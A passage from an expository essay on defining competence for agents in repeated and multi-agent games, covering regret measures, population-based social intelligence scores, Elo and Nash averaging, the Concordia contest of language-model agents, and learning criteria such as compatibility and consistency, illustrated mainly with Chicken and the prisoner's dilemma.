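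2. In each round, the agent picks an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, the agent multiplies each action's weight by e^(−ε × loss), using the loss that action would have brought in that round. The number ε is the learning rate.

In Chicken, each time Column yields, yielding would have lost the other driver 0.25 more than daring, so the weight on yielding falls relative to the weight on daring. The reverse happens each time Column dares. With ε = 0.24, after Column has yielded in 90 of 100 rounds, the driver dares with a probability of about 99%.

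With N actions and T rounds, the expected regret is at most (ln N)/ε + εT/8. A small ε makes the first term large because the agent learns slowly, and a large ε makes the second term large because it overreacts. *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) gives the rate that balances the two, ε = √(8 ln N / T), and the resulting bound:

R_T ≤ √((T/2) · ln N)

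For Chicken, the bound is about 0.24 points per round over 100 rounds and 0.024 over 10,000. It holds for any sequence of moves.

The proof tracks the sum of all the weights. When the agent's expected loss is large, the actions with most of the weight have done badly, so the sum shrinks a lot. But the sum cannot fall below the weight of the best action, which is e^(−ε × its total loss). So if the agent's total loss is large, the best action's total loss must be almost as large.

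An agent with low regret also averages at least about the security value, v, in the long run. Against any given moves, the best fixed action earns at least as much as the safest strategy, which averages at least v. In Chicken, a low-regret driver averages at least about 1, and about 3.6 against the Column that yields nine times in ten. Low regret seems clearly better than the security value as a measure of competence, at least when the agent's actions don't affect later moves, as with a farmer and the weather.

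Because other agents do react, external regret can be low for the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. External regret holds tit-for-tat's moves fixed at one cooperation and 99 defections. Always cooperating against those moves would have earned only 3, so the defector's external regret is zero. But if the agent had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 300.

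The cooperator does badly by the same measure, with a regret of 200, because tit-for-tat cooperated 100 times and defecting against those moves would have earned 500. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) points out that this regret grows steadily with the number of rounds, while constant defection has none. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) notes that external regret also grows steadily for two tit-for-tat players, who cooperate throughout.

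Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that the benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the moves the agent really made while the agent plays different ones. An agent that is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad," as they put it, can then get a perfect score by provoking its opponent into making every action equally bad.

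### Policy regret

Arora and his co-authors propose *policy regret* instead, which measures how much more another strategy would have earned, counting how the others would have reacted to it. In terms of payoffs, their basic version is

P_T = max_y Σ_t U_t(y, …, y) − Σ_t U_t(a_1, …, a_t)

U_t is the payoff in round t after the agent's whole sequence of actions so far, so it includes the opponent's reactions. The comparison is with an agent that had played the same action y from the start. Against tit-for-tat, this reverses the ranking:

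| Strategy over 100 rounds | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

A comparison with all strategies would be slightly stricter. The best strategy is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 302, 2 more than the cooperator earns.

An agent can't always aim for low regret of both kinds. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, describe an opponent against which a low value of either rules out a low value of the other. Suppose an agent has two actions and gets 0.5 for repeating the action of the last two rounds, 0.9 for switching after two equal actions, and nothing if its last two actions differed. The best it can do in the long run is to repeat one action forever. But in every round, the other action would have paid 0.4 more, so its external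 regret keeps growing. (The paper's sketch of the proof pays 1 for switching, but then an agent that switches every second round has low regret of both kinds.)

The conflict between low external regret and low policy regret disappears if both players use stable methods, such as multiplicative weights. The last few moves hardly change what a stable method does next, so an agent facing one has little to gain from steering it. Arora and Dinitz's team prove that low external regret implies low policy regret in this case. The result doesn't cover tit-for-tat, whose next move depends entirely on the agent's last one. Liu and colleagues object for this reason that the stability assumption removes much of the opponent's power to adapt.

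Policy regret is much closer to what we mean by competence, but no agent can keep it low against every opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari give a short proof. Take any agent, and let y be an action it plays in the first round with probability p > 0. In every later round, its opponent gives it the maximum loss of 1 if its first action was y and a loss of 0 otherwise, regardless of what the agent does later. The agent then loses p(T − 1) on average, whereas it would have lost nothing by repeating any other action. Its policy regret therefore grows in proportion to T, even though its external regret is zero because all actions have the same loss within each round.

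It would be wrong to call this agent incompetent, because it could not have known which first move would be fatal, and another opponent might punish the opposite move. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) gives a milder example with two possible partners. An agent that knew which partner it had would average 2, but an agent that doesn't know can do no better than 1.5 against both. Against opponents like these, policy regret partly measures luck, which Legg and Hutter's expected reward was meant to exclude.

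One remedy is to consider only opponents that react to nothing earlier than the agent's last m actions. For these opponents, Arora, Dekel and Tewari show how to turn any method with low external regret into one with low policy regret. The agent plays in blocks of more than m rounds, repeats one action throughout each block, and gives the learning method only the block's average result. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent is reacting only to the repeated action, so the average is close to what that action would earn if the agent always played it.

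Tit-for-tat has m = 1. In blocks of ten rounds, defecting for a whole block after a block of cooperation averages (5 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.4 per round, while cooperating for a whole block after a block of defection averages (0 + 9 × 3)/10 = 2.7. Comparing blocks shows that cooperating yields a higher average payoff, which comparing single rounds does not show.

The drawback is slower learning. The bound on total regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. With two actions and m = 1, its leading term allows an average regret of about 92% of the payoff range after 100 rounds, which guarantees almost nothing, and about 4% after a million rounds.

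A short memory also doesn't ensure that an opponent forgives. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects whenever either player defected in the previous round remembers only one round, but after a single defection by the agent it defects forever, because each of its own defections triggers the next. An agent that defects for one block to see what happens would lose this opponent's cooperation for good. For this reason, *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) rules out opponents that remember a sliding window of recent rounds.

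Liu and colleagues use a version of policy regret that compares the agent with strategies that can react and change over time. They prove that average regret can't reliably go to zero unless the comparison strategy changes slowly and both that strategy and the opponents have imperfect memory. They therefore assume that the influence of old rounds fades exponentially. Low regret is then possible, although their most general method needs a solver for problems that may be computationally intractable.

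Chicken shows why the opponent's reactions matter. Suppose Column dares until Row has dared three times in a row, and yields from then on. Over 100 rounds, a Row that always yields gets 100 and has no external regret, because yielding is the best reply to every move Column made. If Row had always dared, it would have crashed three times and then collected 4 in each of the remaining 97 rounds, for a total of 388.

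Poland and Hutter ran repeated Chicken with a learning method that gives control to one strategy for longer and longer periods. The method learned to dare against any opponent that yields after a fixed number of dares, however large that number was. But when it played AIXI, a learning agent Hutter designed, AIXI also tried to dare and learned faster, so the method settled for yielding. AIXI failed to learn to dare against the stubborn opponents that the method had beaten. Poland and Hutter doubt that any balance between trying new actions and using known ones is best against every opponent.

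### Assuming a minimum of rationality

Another way to exclude strange opponents is to assume that they aren't foolish. Tennenholtz, in *Rational Competitive Analysis*, starts from the difference between what an agent earned and what it could have earned had it known what the others would do:

regret(s, o) = max_t U(t, o) − U(s, o)

A *competitive strategy* minimizes the largest possible regret. In Chicken, yielding has a regret of 1 if Column yields, and daring has a regret of 1 if Column dares. Choosing between them with a coin toss has an expected regret of 0.5 in both cases, so it is the competitive strategy. It is much less cautious than always yielding.

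A *rationally competitive strategy* does the same, but considers only opponents that avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. In Chicken this restriction changes nothing, because neither move dominates the other.

Tennenholtz's trading example shows when it does matter. A customer wants 100 units of a good, and the price that a supplier can get changes unpredictably from round to round, between $2 and $10 a unit, say. The supplier can accept the current price or wait, and accepts in the last round if it hasn't done so before. Accepting at price Y may mean missing $10, a regret of 10 − Y per unit. Waiting may mean ending up with $2, a regret of Y − 2. The two are equal at $6, so the supplier should accept from $6 upwards. (The paper prints the threshold as half the difference between the two limits, but equating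 the regrets gives their midpoint.)

Now add a rival supplier. Whoever accepts first supplies everything, and if both accept in the same round, each supplies half. Suppose two rounds remain:

- **Any rival:** If the supplier accepts at Y, it gets 100Y, but it may miss $1,000, because the rival might have passed twice while the price rose to $10. If it waits, it may get only $100, for half the order at $2. The regrets 1,000 − 100Y and 100Y − 100 are equal at $5.50.
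- **A rival that avoids dominated strategies:** Passing in the last round earns nothing and accepting earns something, so the rival will accept. The supplier can then hope for only half the order, or $500. The regrets 500 − 100Y and 100Y − 100 are equal at $3.

Assuming a little rationality lowers the supplier's largest possible regret in this round from $450 to $200. But Tennenholtz wanted guarantees because other agents may fail. If the rival is a faulty program that passes in the last round, a supplier that accepted at $3 may miss out on $700, which is more than the $450 it would have risked by assuming nothing.

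The assumption also does little before the end of a repeated game. Tennenholtz proves that it affects only the last round in games where each player's best payoff is at least twice its second best. In earlier rounds, an opponent may have reason to make almost any move, since it might expect a reward later. For example, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is dominated in a single round, but it is sensible against tit-for-tat until the last round.

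Stronger guarantees therefore depend on assuming a narrower range of opponents, and they can fail if that assumption is wrong. In Chicken, suppose Row assumes that Column yields at least 60% of the time. Daring then guarantees an expected payoff of 2.4 and yielding only 2.2, so the safest strategy switches from yielding to daring, and the guarantee rises from 1 to 2.4. If Column always dares instead, Row gets 0 by daring. Row can use worst-case analysis to calculate what each assumption would guarantee, but not to justify the 60%, which has to come from knowledge of the drivers Row is likely to meet.

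## Competence as average performance against a population of other agents

A definition of competence can include what is known about the other agents by specifying a *population*, a set of agents with a weight for each. An agent's score is its weighted average payoff against this population, rather than its payoff against the one opponent it happens to meet or the worst one it could meet.

### A formula for social intelligence

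In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo extend Legg and Hutter's measure in this way. They define *social intelligence* as how well an agent performs across many environments that contain other agents. They distinguish this from being sociable, so a generous extrovert who does badly by his own aims is not socially intelligent in their sense. Their notion is therefore very close to competence:

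Υ(π) = Σ_μ w_M(μ) · Σ_i w_S(i, μ) · Σ_l w_L(l) · R_i(μ[l ← π])

The formula has three layers of averaging:

- **Environments.** μ is an environment, such as the rules of chess, and w_M(μ) is its weight.
- **Slots.** i is the position the agent takes, such as White or Black, and w_S is the weight of that position.
- **Line-ups.** l is a list of the agents that fill the other positions, and w_L is the weight of that list.

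R_i is agent π's expected average reward in slot i alongside line-up l. If each set of weights adds up to 1, Υ is a weighted average.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo keep the number of weights manageable by giving each agent a weight and multiplying these to get the weight of a line-up. If yielding drivers have a weight of 0.8, a line-up of two of them has a weight of 0.64. This assumes that agents meet at random. The weights are also the same in every environment, so a chess master has the same weight in football as in chess. Both assumptions are convenient, but people mostly choose their company, and choose differently for different activities.

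The formula applies to both rivals and partners. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define *competitive social intelligence* as the ability to do well when others compete for the same rewards, and *cooperative social intelligence* as the ability to do well when others share them. They measure how competitive or cooperative an environment is by the correlation between the rewards in two slots as the line-up changes. A correlation of −1 means the environment is completely competitive, and +1 means it is completely cooperative.

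Chicken's place on this scale depends on which drivers are tested. If the driver under test always dares, both drivers do better when the other one yields (4 and 1 instead of 0 and 0), so the correlation between their payoffs is +1 and the game counts as cooperative. If the driver under test always yields, the other driver gains by daring and the tested driver loses (the payoffs go from 3 and 3 to 1 and 4), so the correlation is −1 and the game counts as competitive. A test group with equal numbers of both kinds of driver gives an average of 0, which counts as neither.

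### What a test needs

Putting two agents in one environment doesn't make a test social. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents that each look for the way out of their own copy of a maze. The examiner could average the two results and give both agents that number. Their rewards would then be identical, although neither agent had influenced anything the other did. A good test therefore needs several properties:

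- The agents' actions change when the line-up changes.
- Their rewards change too, since agents can react to one another without anything being at stake.
- Agents gain by anticipating what the others will do.
- Different agents get different scores, and the comparisons between them don't run in circles.
- The test measures social ability and not, say, arithmetic, and it does so reliably in a reasonable time.

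Anticipation is the hardest of these to measure. For competitive settings, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo compare the reward an agent earns against the opponent that suits it best with the reward it earns against an opponent that acts at random. In Chicken, a driver that always dares earns 4 against a driver that always yields and an average of 2 against one that tosses a coin. Its benefit from anticipation is 0.5 on their scale from −1 to 1, even though it dares against every opponent. The measure therefore reflects how easy the opponents are as well as how well the agent predicts them. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo present it only as a simplified approach to an elusive idea.

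A reliable test takes time, because it can only sample from the population. Suppose 55% of drivers yield, so that daring is slightly better on average. If the examiner draws ten opponents at random, fewer than half of them will yield about 26% of the time, and the test will rank yielding above daring. Exactly five will yield another 23% of the time, and the test will show a tie. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also separate the weight of a case from the chance of sampling it, so an examiner can include rare but informative opponents without letting them dominate the score.

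### Who belongs in the population?

More sampling reduces this kind of error, but it can't tell the examiner which population to sample from. In Chicken, the choice decides the ranking:

| Drivers who yield | Average from daring | Average from yielding |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The driver that always dares is more competent than the other driver in the first population but less competent in the last, although neither driver has changed.

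Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A driver that could tell yielders from darers in time would dare against yielders and yield to darers, earning 3.4 in the first population and 1.6 in the last. It would outperform both simpler drivers in every mixed population because it would never do worse than either of them against any opponent. But when each of two agents does better against some opponents, either can come out ahead, depending on the weights.

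Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, and one could do the same for agents. But a program that always yields is about as long as one that always dares, so small differences in length would decide which strategy scores higher. If the program that always yields is one bit shorter, it gets twice the weight. In a population of just these two, 67% of drivers then yield, and daring averages 2.67 against 2.33 for yielding. If the program that always dares is one bit shorter, only 33% yield, and yielding averages 1.67 against 1.33 for daring. Which program is shorter depends on the programming language, so the choice of language alone can reverse the ranking.

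A more basic objection is that a strategy's short description is weak evidence that many agents follow it. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between hypotheses when one knows little else, whereas the agents that exist depend on what people have trained, bred or built, just as the drivers on the road depend on how people learn to drive. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, suspect that Legg and Hutter's weights lean too heavily on the simplest tasks, and this worry is more serious when the weights are applied to opponents. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, notes that the difficulty of a game depends on its rules but most of all on the opponents.

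Another proposal is to refine the population in steps. An examiner who wants socially demanding opponents has to know which agents are socially intelligent, which is what the test was supposed to find out. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe an earlier attempt to get around this circularity, in which the examiner starts with some population, raises the weight of the agents that perform best, and repeats. They doubt that a definition of social intelligence follows easily from it. Chicken supports their doubt. Starting from 80% yielders, the darers do better, so their weight rises. Starting from 20% yielders, the weight of the yielders rises. If the steps are small, the population approaches an even split from either side. This is the only mix in which both drivers score the same, exactly 2, so the test can't distinguish them.

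Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo recommend a diverse but limited population, which could mix random agents, agents with fixed rules, learners and humans, with a cap on the programs' size or resources. They also state exactly what a score refers to, as in "playing chess against the ten best players in Spain" with White and with equal weight on each opponent. This seems the right way to report a result. The weights can be looked up if we already know which opponents an agent will meet, but the choice of population is still open if we want a single number for competence in general.

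### Elo ratings

Rating systems seem to offer a way around this choice. Chess players meet different opponents, so their average results are not comparable, and the Elo system corrects for this by giving each player a number r based on wins and losses. The predicted probability that player i beats player j is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76% of the time. After each match, the system takes the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), subtracts the predicted probability of winning, and adds 16 or 32 times the difference to the player's rating. A player therefore gains more points for beating a stronger opponent. If the predicted probabilities were always accurate, a player's rating would not depend on which opponents it had played.

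Elo ratings can predict winning probabilities correctly only if a single number captures each player's skill. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the ratings fit the true probabilities if and only if, for any three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero. Rock-paper-scissors violates this condition. Rock, Paper and Scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts that each wins half its games against either of the others, although Paper always beats Rock.

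Such circles also occur among strong players of the board game Go. Balduzzi and colleagues report that one version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of their games, the second beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi's team added a few numbers to each player's rating to describe how its style interacts with others', and this gave the correct favourite in all three. But players described by several numbers can no longer be placed in a simple ranking.

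### What copies do to a rating

An agent's Elo rating also depends on the population. Suppose Rock, Paper and Scissors play each other many times and all get a rating of 0. Then a second, identical Scissors joins. Each Scissors beats Paper, loses to Rock and breaks even with the other Scissors. Rock now beats two of its three opponents and Paper beats only one, so Rock's rating rises and Paper's falls.

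Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings settle where each player's total predicted wins match its total actual wins. Here, the ratings are about 92 for Rock, 0 for both Scissors and −92 for Paper. They give Rock a 0.74 chance of beating Paper and a 0.63 chance of beating each Scissors, which add up to match its two actual wins. Adding a copy of Scissors has therefore made Rock the top-rated player, and its rating predicts that it will usually beat Paper, although it always loses to Paper.

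Balduzzi and colleagues designed *Nash averaging* to prevent this. It treats the table of results as a new zero-sum game in which two imaginary players each pick an agent from the list, and a player's payoff is the margin by which their agent beats the other's. The method finds this game's Nash equilibrium or, if there are several, the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly across the agents. An agent's rating is its expected payoff against an opponent drawn with those probabilities, so an examiner does not have to choose how to weight the opponents. When a second Scissors is added, the two copies share the original's weight, and every rating stays the same.

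Voting theory offers further methods. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, treat each task or match as a voter that ranks the agents, and combine the votes by a voting rule. *Copeland's rule* gives an agent one point for every other agent it beats in a majority of votes, and half a point for a tie. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities over the agents such that no other set beats it on average, which again comes from the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, this time with vote margins as payoffs. The four methods respond to the extra copy as follows:

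| Method | Rock, Paper and Scissors | After a second Scissors joins |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 0 each | Rock 92, each Scissors 0, Paper −92 |
| Copeland's rule | 1 each | Rock 2, each Scissors 1.5, Paper 1 |
| Nash averaging | 0 each | 0 each |
| Maximal lottery | 1/3 each | Rock 1/3, Paper 1/3, both Scissors together 1/3 |

Adding copies of an agent to the population can distort Elo ratings even when no agents beat each other in a cycle. In an example by Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the population, Elo predicts that A has less than a two-thirds chance of beating C.

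Resistance to copies is only one desirable property of a voting rule. It seems that an agent that beats every other head to head should win. And if a rule picks the same winner on two separate sets of tasks, it should pick that winner when the sets are combined. No rule that picks its winners without using chance can meet both requirements. In a made-up pentathlon from Lanctot and colleagues, athlete C beats each of A and B in most events, yet two familiar rules, counting first places and giving points for each place, produce a tie between A and C. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries because they meet both requirements and resist copies, which is possible because they can return probabilities instead of a single winner.

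### Chicken without weights

These methods work best in contests with a winner and a loser. In Chicken, the obvious winner is the driver with the higher payoff, so a darer beats a yielder by 4 to 1 and all other meetings are ties. All four methods then rank darers above yielders in any population that contains both, even one in which 80% of drivers dare and a darer averages 0.8 while a yielder averages 1.4. The rankings no longer depend on the weights because the methods now measure who comes out ahead of whom instead of average payoff.

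One can instead treat each opponent as a task and measure how much an agent earns against it. Balduzzi and colleagues apply Nash averaging to tasks too, with one imaginary player picking an agent and the other picking the task on which that agent will do worst. In Chicken, the second player always picks the opponent that dares, since both moves earn less against it than against one that yields. Agents are therefore scored only against opponents that dare, so yielding gets 1 and daring gets 0. This is the same result as the security value, which also ranks the most timid driver highest.

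Lanctot and colleagues criticise Nash averaging because it may discard most of the available tasks. They add that it needs scores that are comparable across tasks and that its results can change a lot depending on which agents are included. Discarding tasks can have a large effect in practice. When Balduzzi and colleagues used Nash averaging to re-examine results on Atari video games, human players tied with the best programs of the time.

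Voting keeps all the tasks, but it again weights them by how often they appear in the population. Each opponent that yields counts as a vote for daring, and each that dares counts as a vote for yielding, so the more common type of opponent determines which strategy wins. Lanctot and colleagues see this as an advantage because the evaluator can decide openly how much each task matters. They reject the idea that copies of a task should make no difference, since the evaluator would then have no way to mark a task as important.

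Votes also record only which move is better, not by how much. If 60% of drivers yield, daring wins the vote by 60 to 40. Daring would still win if a crash were worth −100 instead of 0, even though it would then average −37.6 and yielding would average 2.2. Ignoring amounts is sensible when the tasks use different units, as archery and cycling do, but when an agent's payoffs are all on one scale, it discards what the agent cares about most.

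Other researchers have tried to extend Nash averaging beyond zero-sum games. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), an earlier extension rates strategies by equilibria in games with any number of players and any payoffs, but doesn't guarantee that ratings stay the same when strategies are copied. The paper proposes a general method meant to provide that guarantee. Rating by equilibrium is also difficult in Chicken, because each of the three equilibria ranks daring and yielding differently, so choosing an equilibrium is another way of choosing the population.

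### Concordia

Researchers have also tried to measure how well agents do with a range of unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest for agents built on language models. Concordia is a simulator in which agents describe their attempted actions in plain language, and another language model, the game master, decides what happens. Its forerunner, Melting Pot, tested whether agents trained by trial and error could deal with new partners in mixed-motive settings.

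Smith and colleagues extend Legg and Hutter's definition to cover a range of co-players as well as a range of environments. They define *cooperative intelligence* as an agent's ability to reach goals that bring mutual gains across these environments and co-players. The agent under test is the *focal* agent, and the organisers supply *background* agents with strategies such as naive altruism, stubbornness or cooperating only with those who cooperate. Each scenario combines a set of rules, a background strategy and one of two modes. Most agents follow the focal strategy in *resident* mode and the background strategy in *visitor* mode.

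The mode can matter as much as the background strategy. Suppose the background drivers in Chicken always yield, and four in five drivers that an agent meets belong to the majority. A focal strategy of always yielding earns 3 in both modes. A strategy of always daring earns 3.2 as a visitor, because it mostly meets yielders, but 0.8 as a resident, because it mostly meets copies of itself. In resident mode, the population therefore changes with the strategy being tested, and the average mostly measures how well that strategy performs once it has become common.

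The contest used five kinds of situation:

- Friends choose a pub, but have different favourites and may find one closed.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants in a reality show play small games, including Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, and talk before they choose.

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. All agents ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that teams competed on design rather than computing budget. The organisers tested the agents on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scenarios that called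 for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. These results come from one small model from 2024 and are no guide to what later models can do.

The rankings are more relevant to the definition of competence. The organisers first rated every agent in the unseen scenarios with preset partners. Then they had the top five and the baseline play with one another:

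| Agent | Elo with preset partners (rank of 26) | Elo with one another (rank of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| Super agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| Cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

MegaMind won the first round but came last in the second, behind even the baseline. Its designers had built it to choose a personality that would counter its opponents, while Cgcal's designer had built that agent to look for common ground while still pursuing its own profit. A single contest can't establish that countering works on preset partners and fails on capable ones, though these results are consistent with that.

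Some of the change may also be noise. MegaMind led Cgcal by 24 points in the first round, which predicts that it would beat Cgcal about 53% of the time. Smith and colleagues warn that Elo can be unstable when agents are this close, and they list the ratings without margins of error. They also ranked the agents by three voting rules, and the rankings depended on the rule. On the first-round data, Copeland's rule put Cgcal joint second and the ranked pairs rule put it eighth. In the second round, though, Cgcal came first under Elo and all three voting rules, and MegaMind came no higher than fourth under the voting rules. The evidence for a real change at the top is therefore fairly good but not conclusive. Several teams also reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the unseen ones, so the teams may have tuned them to particular situations.

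The contest avoided part of the weighting problem by limiting which situations count. Smith and colleagues aim for scenarios in which the focal agent does well if, and only if, it takes the opportunities for mutual gain, though they added some uncooperative partners to see whether agents would adapt. In scenarios that meet this condition, one score can measure both an agent's own success and its contribution to a good joint outcome. A single round of Chicken in a population where 80% of drivers yield does not meet it, because a driver earns the most by daring, which prevents the outcome that is best for the pair.

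## Competence as individual skill plus skill at reaching good joint outcomes

When an agent's own success conflicts with the best joint outcome, a single score has to favour one of them. Several researchers have therefore set separate conditions for how well an agent does for itself and how well it and the other agents do together.

### Three conditions for a learning agent

An early proposal of this kind comes from Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*. They consider an agent that plays a known game many times against one opponent, and they set three conditions on its average payoff per round:

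- **Targeted optimality.** Against any opponent from a chosen class, the agent earns at least V_BR − ε, where V_BR is what a best response to that opponent would earn.
- **Compatibility.** Against a copy of itself, the agent earns at least V_self − ε. To find V_self, list the Nash equilibria that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates (by being at least as good for everyone and better for someone), and take the one that is worst for the agent.
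- **Safety.** Against any opponent at all, the agent earns at least v − ε, where v is its security value.

The agent may fail with a small probability δ. The number of rounds it needs may grow only polynomially as ε and δ shrink.

Powers and Shoham think that replacing the compatibility condition by adding the agent's copy to the chosen class would be too weak. Suppose two agents each pick A or B. Both get 2 if they both pick A, 1 if they both pick B, and 0 if they differ. Two copies that always pick B are best responding to each other, yet each gets half of what it could. The compatibility condition requires that each get 2, because the equilibrium at A is better for both than any other.

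Compatibility requires much less in Chicken. A driver gets 4, 2 or 1 in the three equilibria, and none of them dominates another, so V_self is 1, the same as the security value. Compatibility helps when the agents agree on which equilibrium is best, but it adds nothing in Chicken because they disagree.

Powers and Shoham built an algorithm that meets all three conditions when the chosen class consists of opponents that play each move with a fixed probability:

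1. The agent starts as a bully. It plays the strategy that would earn it the most if the opponent gave a best response, which in Chicken means daring.
2. If bullying earns less than expected, the agent sometimes switches to a best response to the opponent's moves so far.
3. After a trial period, it settles on one approach. If the opponent's play looks stable, it plays a best response. Otherwise it continues to bully if that has worked, and responds to the opponent's recent moves if it hasn't.
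4. Whenever its average payoff falls below the security value, it plays its safest strategy for a while.

The algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the range of the payoffs, so halving ε requires eight times as many rounds.

They also ran a tournament across many types of game, with 200,000 rounds per match. An algorithm that only bullies did well against opponents that learn, including the new algorithm, which always gives way to it in games like Chicken. But when each algorithm played a copy of itself, the bullying algorithms came near the bottom and the new algorithm came a close second. Skill at exploiting opponents that adapt therefore didn't carry over to playing against equals.

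Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006) extend the idea to any number of players in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*. They want agents using the algorithm to earn at least what their joint best response would earn against opponents in the chosen class, even if the remaining players collude against them. In their view, a designer has to guess which class of opponents the agents will face, guard against a wrong guess, and take advantage of meeting other agents that use the same algorithm.

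### Consistency and compatibility

An agent will often meet a learner that is neither in the chosen class nor a copy of itself. Powers and Shoham then promise only the security value. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, ask for more. They define a *socially intelligent class* of agents by two conditions (this is a different notion from the average score of the same name):

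- **Consistency.** Against every possible partner, a member's average regret over T rounds is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Compatibility.** When two members of the class meet, both earn within ε of what they would get in some undominated equilibrium of the single-round game, again with probability at least 1 − δ. Undominated here means that no other equilibrium is better for both.

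Loftin and his co-authors allow two kinds of regret. The first is external regret, and the second is the shortfall compared with *fictitious play*, a method that responds in each round to how often the partner has made each move so far. The second standard is easier to meet, because fictitious play never earns more than the best fixed action would have. They include the second kind because people and most other real agents are more likely to build a rough model of a partner than to run an algorithm that guarantees low external regret.

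To prove that such agents can exist, they describe a *fallback strategy*. The members of a class agree in advance on a convention, which names one undominated equilibrium for every game they might play. Each member then does the following:

1. It plays its part in the agreed equilibrium and adds up its regret.
2. If the total reaches a set threshold, it switches for good to a consistent learning method, such as fictitious play or multiplicative weights.

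The threshold applies to regret because the equilibrium may involve chance moves, so one unexpected move doesn't prove that the partner has broken the convention. If both follow the convention, neither is likely to build up much regret, since each is best responding to the other. The threshold is slightly below the permitted total, which leaves room for regret from the round when the agent notices a problem.

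For the version based on fictitious play, Loftin and his co-authors prove that the agent meets both conditions when

ε = 2√((2/T) · ln(4/δ)) + 1/T

with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ is 5%, this permits a shortfall of about 60% of the payoff range over 100 rounds, but only 6% over 10,000. They prove a similar result for external regret with multiplicative weights. (The printed formula there includes a term that grows with T. Dividing that term by T, as an average per round requires, gives a tolerance of about 5% over 10,000 rounds with two moves.)

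Consistency can rule out the best joint outcome. In Chicken, if both drivers always yield, each has an external regret of 1 per round. A driver who switched to always daring would gain 1 in each round where both had yielded and lose 1 in each round where only that driver had yielded. A driver without regret must therefore yield alone at least as often as both yield together. If this holds for both drivers, they can yield together in at most a third of the rounds, and their average payoff is at most 2.67, compared with 3 if both always yield.

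### The secret code

Loftin and his co-authors point out a more basic limit. Take any socially intelligent class and have its members open with a short secret sequence of moves. A member that sees the right sequence from its partner then cooperates; otherwise it switches to some consistent learning method. The new class still meets both conditions if the game is long enough that the payoff lost during the opening is small.

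Suppose there are two such classes with different codes. When a member of one meets a member of the other, both see a wrong code and abandon the convention. Each still has low regret, but they may end up in a poor equilibrium. If the payoff is 2 when both play A and 1 when both play B, they might get stuck playing B, although each would have reached A with a member of its own class.

It's hard to call either agent incompetent here. They are like two drivers from countries that drive on different sides of the road. Each drives well at home, and neither convention is better. Compatibility therefore describes an agent's fit with a particular group, and an agent can lose it just by moving to another group.

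Even a very skilled agent cannot always learn the other group's convention as it plays. Loftin and his co-authors show that learning to cooperate with every socially intelligent agent would require learning to cooperate with every consistent agent, because a socially intelligent agent can follow any consistent method with partners who don't know its group's convention. An earlier result shows that learning to cooperate with every consistent agent is impossible in general.

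### Learning another group's conventions

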